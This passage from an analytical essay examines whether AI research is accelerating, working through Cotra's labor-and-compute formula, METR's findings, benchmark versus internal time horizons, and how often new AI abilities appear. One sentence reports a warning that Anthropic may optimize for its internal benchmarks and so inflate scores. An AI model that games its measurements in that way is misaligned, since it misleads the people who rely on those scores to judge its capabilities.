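The factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all the speed-up.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speed-up of about 12.

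The result is sensitive to the first assumption. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress. He said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can match a year-old result with about a sixth of the compute. If algorithms accounted for 80% of past progress, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

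The assumption about experiment compute matters even more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He calculates that accounting for this extra compute would reduce AI's share of the speed-up from METR's 80% to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

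The table applies Cotra's formula under three sets of assumptions, leaving out her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Algorithms' share of past progress | Experiment compute | Labor speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | On its old path | 9 times |
| 80% | On its old path | 5 times |
| 80% | Increased as much as labor | 2.25 times |

The tenfold figure is therefore an inference from a simple model, and reasonable changes to the assumptions lower it by a factor of two to four. The staff estimate of 12 gives it some support, but staff may not know how long their work would have taken without AI. Even the lowest figure in the table would mean a large increase in how fast people can do research.

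Cotra also considers what happens if the effect compounds, with faster researchers building better models that speed them up further. By her naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. But METR compared only two periods. Even if progress doubled in speed between them, showing that the acceleration feeds itself would require a third period that was faster again.

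### A faster trend or a single jump

A sudden improvement can look like a faster trend if the measurement stops soon afterwards. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, but one year it jumps an extra 10 points in a single month. The rate of progress appears to have doubled that year, because the index gained 20 points, but the next year it gains 10 again.

METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on where it divided the data. A break in October 2025 leaves only a year of later results, which one exceptional model could strongly affect. The earlier period matters just as much, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

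Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have been larger and used more compute than the trend would predict, so later models could return to a slower pace. It also warns that Anthropic may optimize for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on the index. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the compute explanation for the year as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a temporary effect from one model.

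Mowshowitz considers it untenable to argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued as before, though he says someone looking only at public models could make that case. Including unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those models are relevant because they show what the company can do before the public sees it. But outsiders can't test them, and a fair comparison has to date old and new models the same way. If an analyst dated older models by their release and newer ones by when they were ready, two months before release, 14 months of progress would appear to have taken 12.

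### Well-specified and open-ended tasks

These trends come mainly from tasks with a clear answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. If the gap is growing, an index of well-specified tasks will overstate how much AI's general usefulness has accelerated. METR's November results, in which models did badly at designing tests, show that there is a gap. Determining whether it is growing would require scores from older models on the same tasks.

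Company records offer a partial check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons predicted by benchmarks with those he derived from work inside OpenAI and Google. He used the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. For the best model available at the start of September, benchmarks predicted 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes.

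A difference in level alone doesn't refute the claim of acceleration. Real assignments may be vague or impossible, and the benchmark estimates here are extrapolated from index scores to task lengths well beyond what METR considers reliable. The growth rate matters more for acceleration, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's record of delegated tasks suggests that researchers may have been delegating harder work over those months, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company for which the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

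There is therefore good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming has accelerated since 2024, and fairly good evidence of a further speed-up at Anthropic since late 2025, though the size of that speed-up is uncertain. The evidence of acceleration is much weaker for research that depends on judgment.

### How often and how abruptly new abilities appear

Time horizons and capability indexes measure whether scores are rising and whether the rise is accelerating, but they don't count new kinds of ability. If a model became able to do something no earlier model could, a capability index might rise by a few points, or not at all if no benchmark covered the ability. No published measurement appears to show that new kinds of ability are arriving more often.

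The best-known examples don't suggest that progress is accelerating. Researchers drew attention to translation in 2019, arithmetic in 2020, prompted reasoning in 2022, backtracking in 2024 and autonomous research in 2026, so the first gap was one year and the rest were two. But someone who counted each branch of mathematics as a separate ability could find dozens of new ones in October 2026 alone. The count also depends on how many tasks people test.

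A useful count would start with a large list of tasks, sorted by kind before anyone saw the results. Researchers would test every model on the whole list with the same prompts and amount of computation, and record the first model to pass a fixed score on each kind. The list would need many tasks that no current model can do. Otherwise the count would fall toward zero as models ran out of tasks to master, even if they were still improving quickly.

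Whether abilities appear more abruptly is a separate question, but faster progress can make it look as though they do. In the time-horizon formula with β equal to 1, a model's chance of success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% as its horizon grows 81-fold, which takes a little over six doublings. That is about 44 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, but only 25 if it doubles every 4. The ability would seem to arrive almost twice as suddenly, even though its relationship to the horizon had not changed.

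Abilities would appear more abruptly in a stronger sense only if β increased, so that the same rise in success took fewer doublings. The 50% and 80% horizons would then move closer together. According to a comment quoted in *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the two have historically moved in lockstep, which suggests that β stayed about the same. This evidence is indirect, because the curve combines many tasks and could hide sudden changes on individual ones. A direct test would need closely spaced checkpoints from several generations of large models, with more than one training run of each, to see whether the same kinds of ability now take a smaller share of training to appear.
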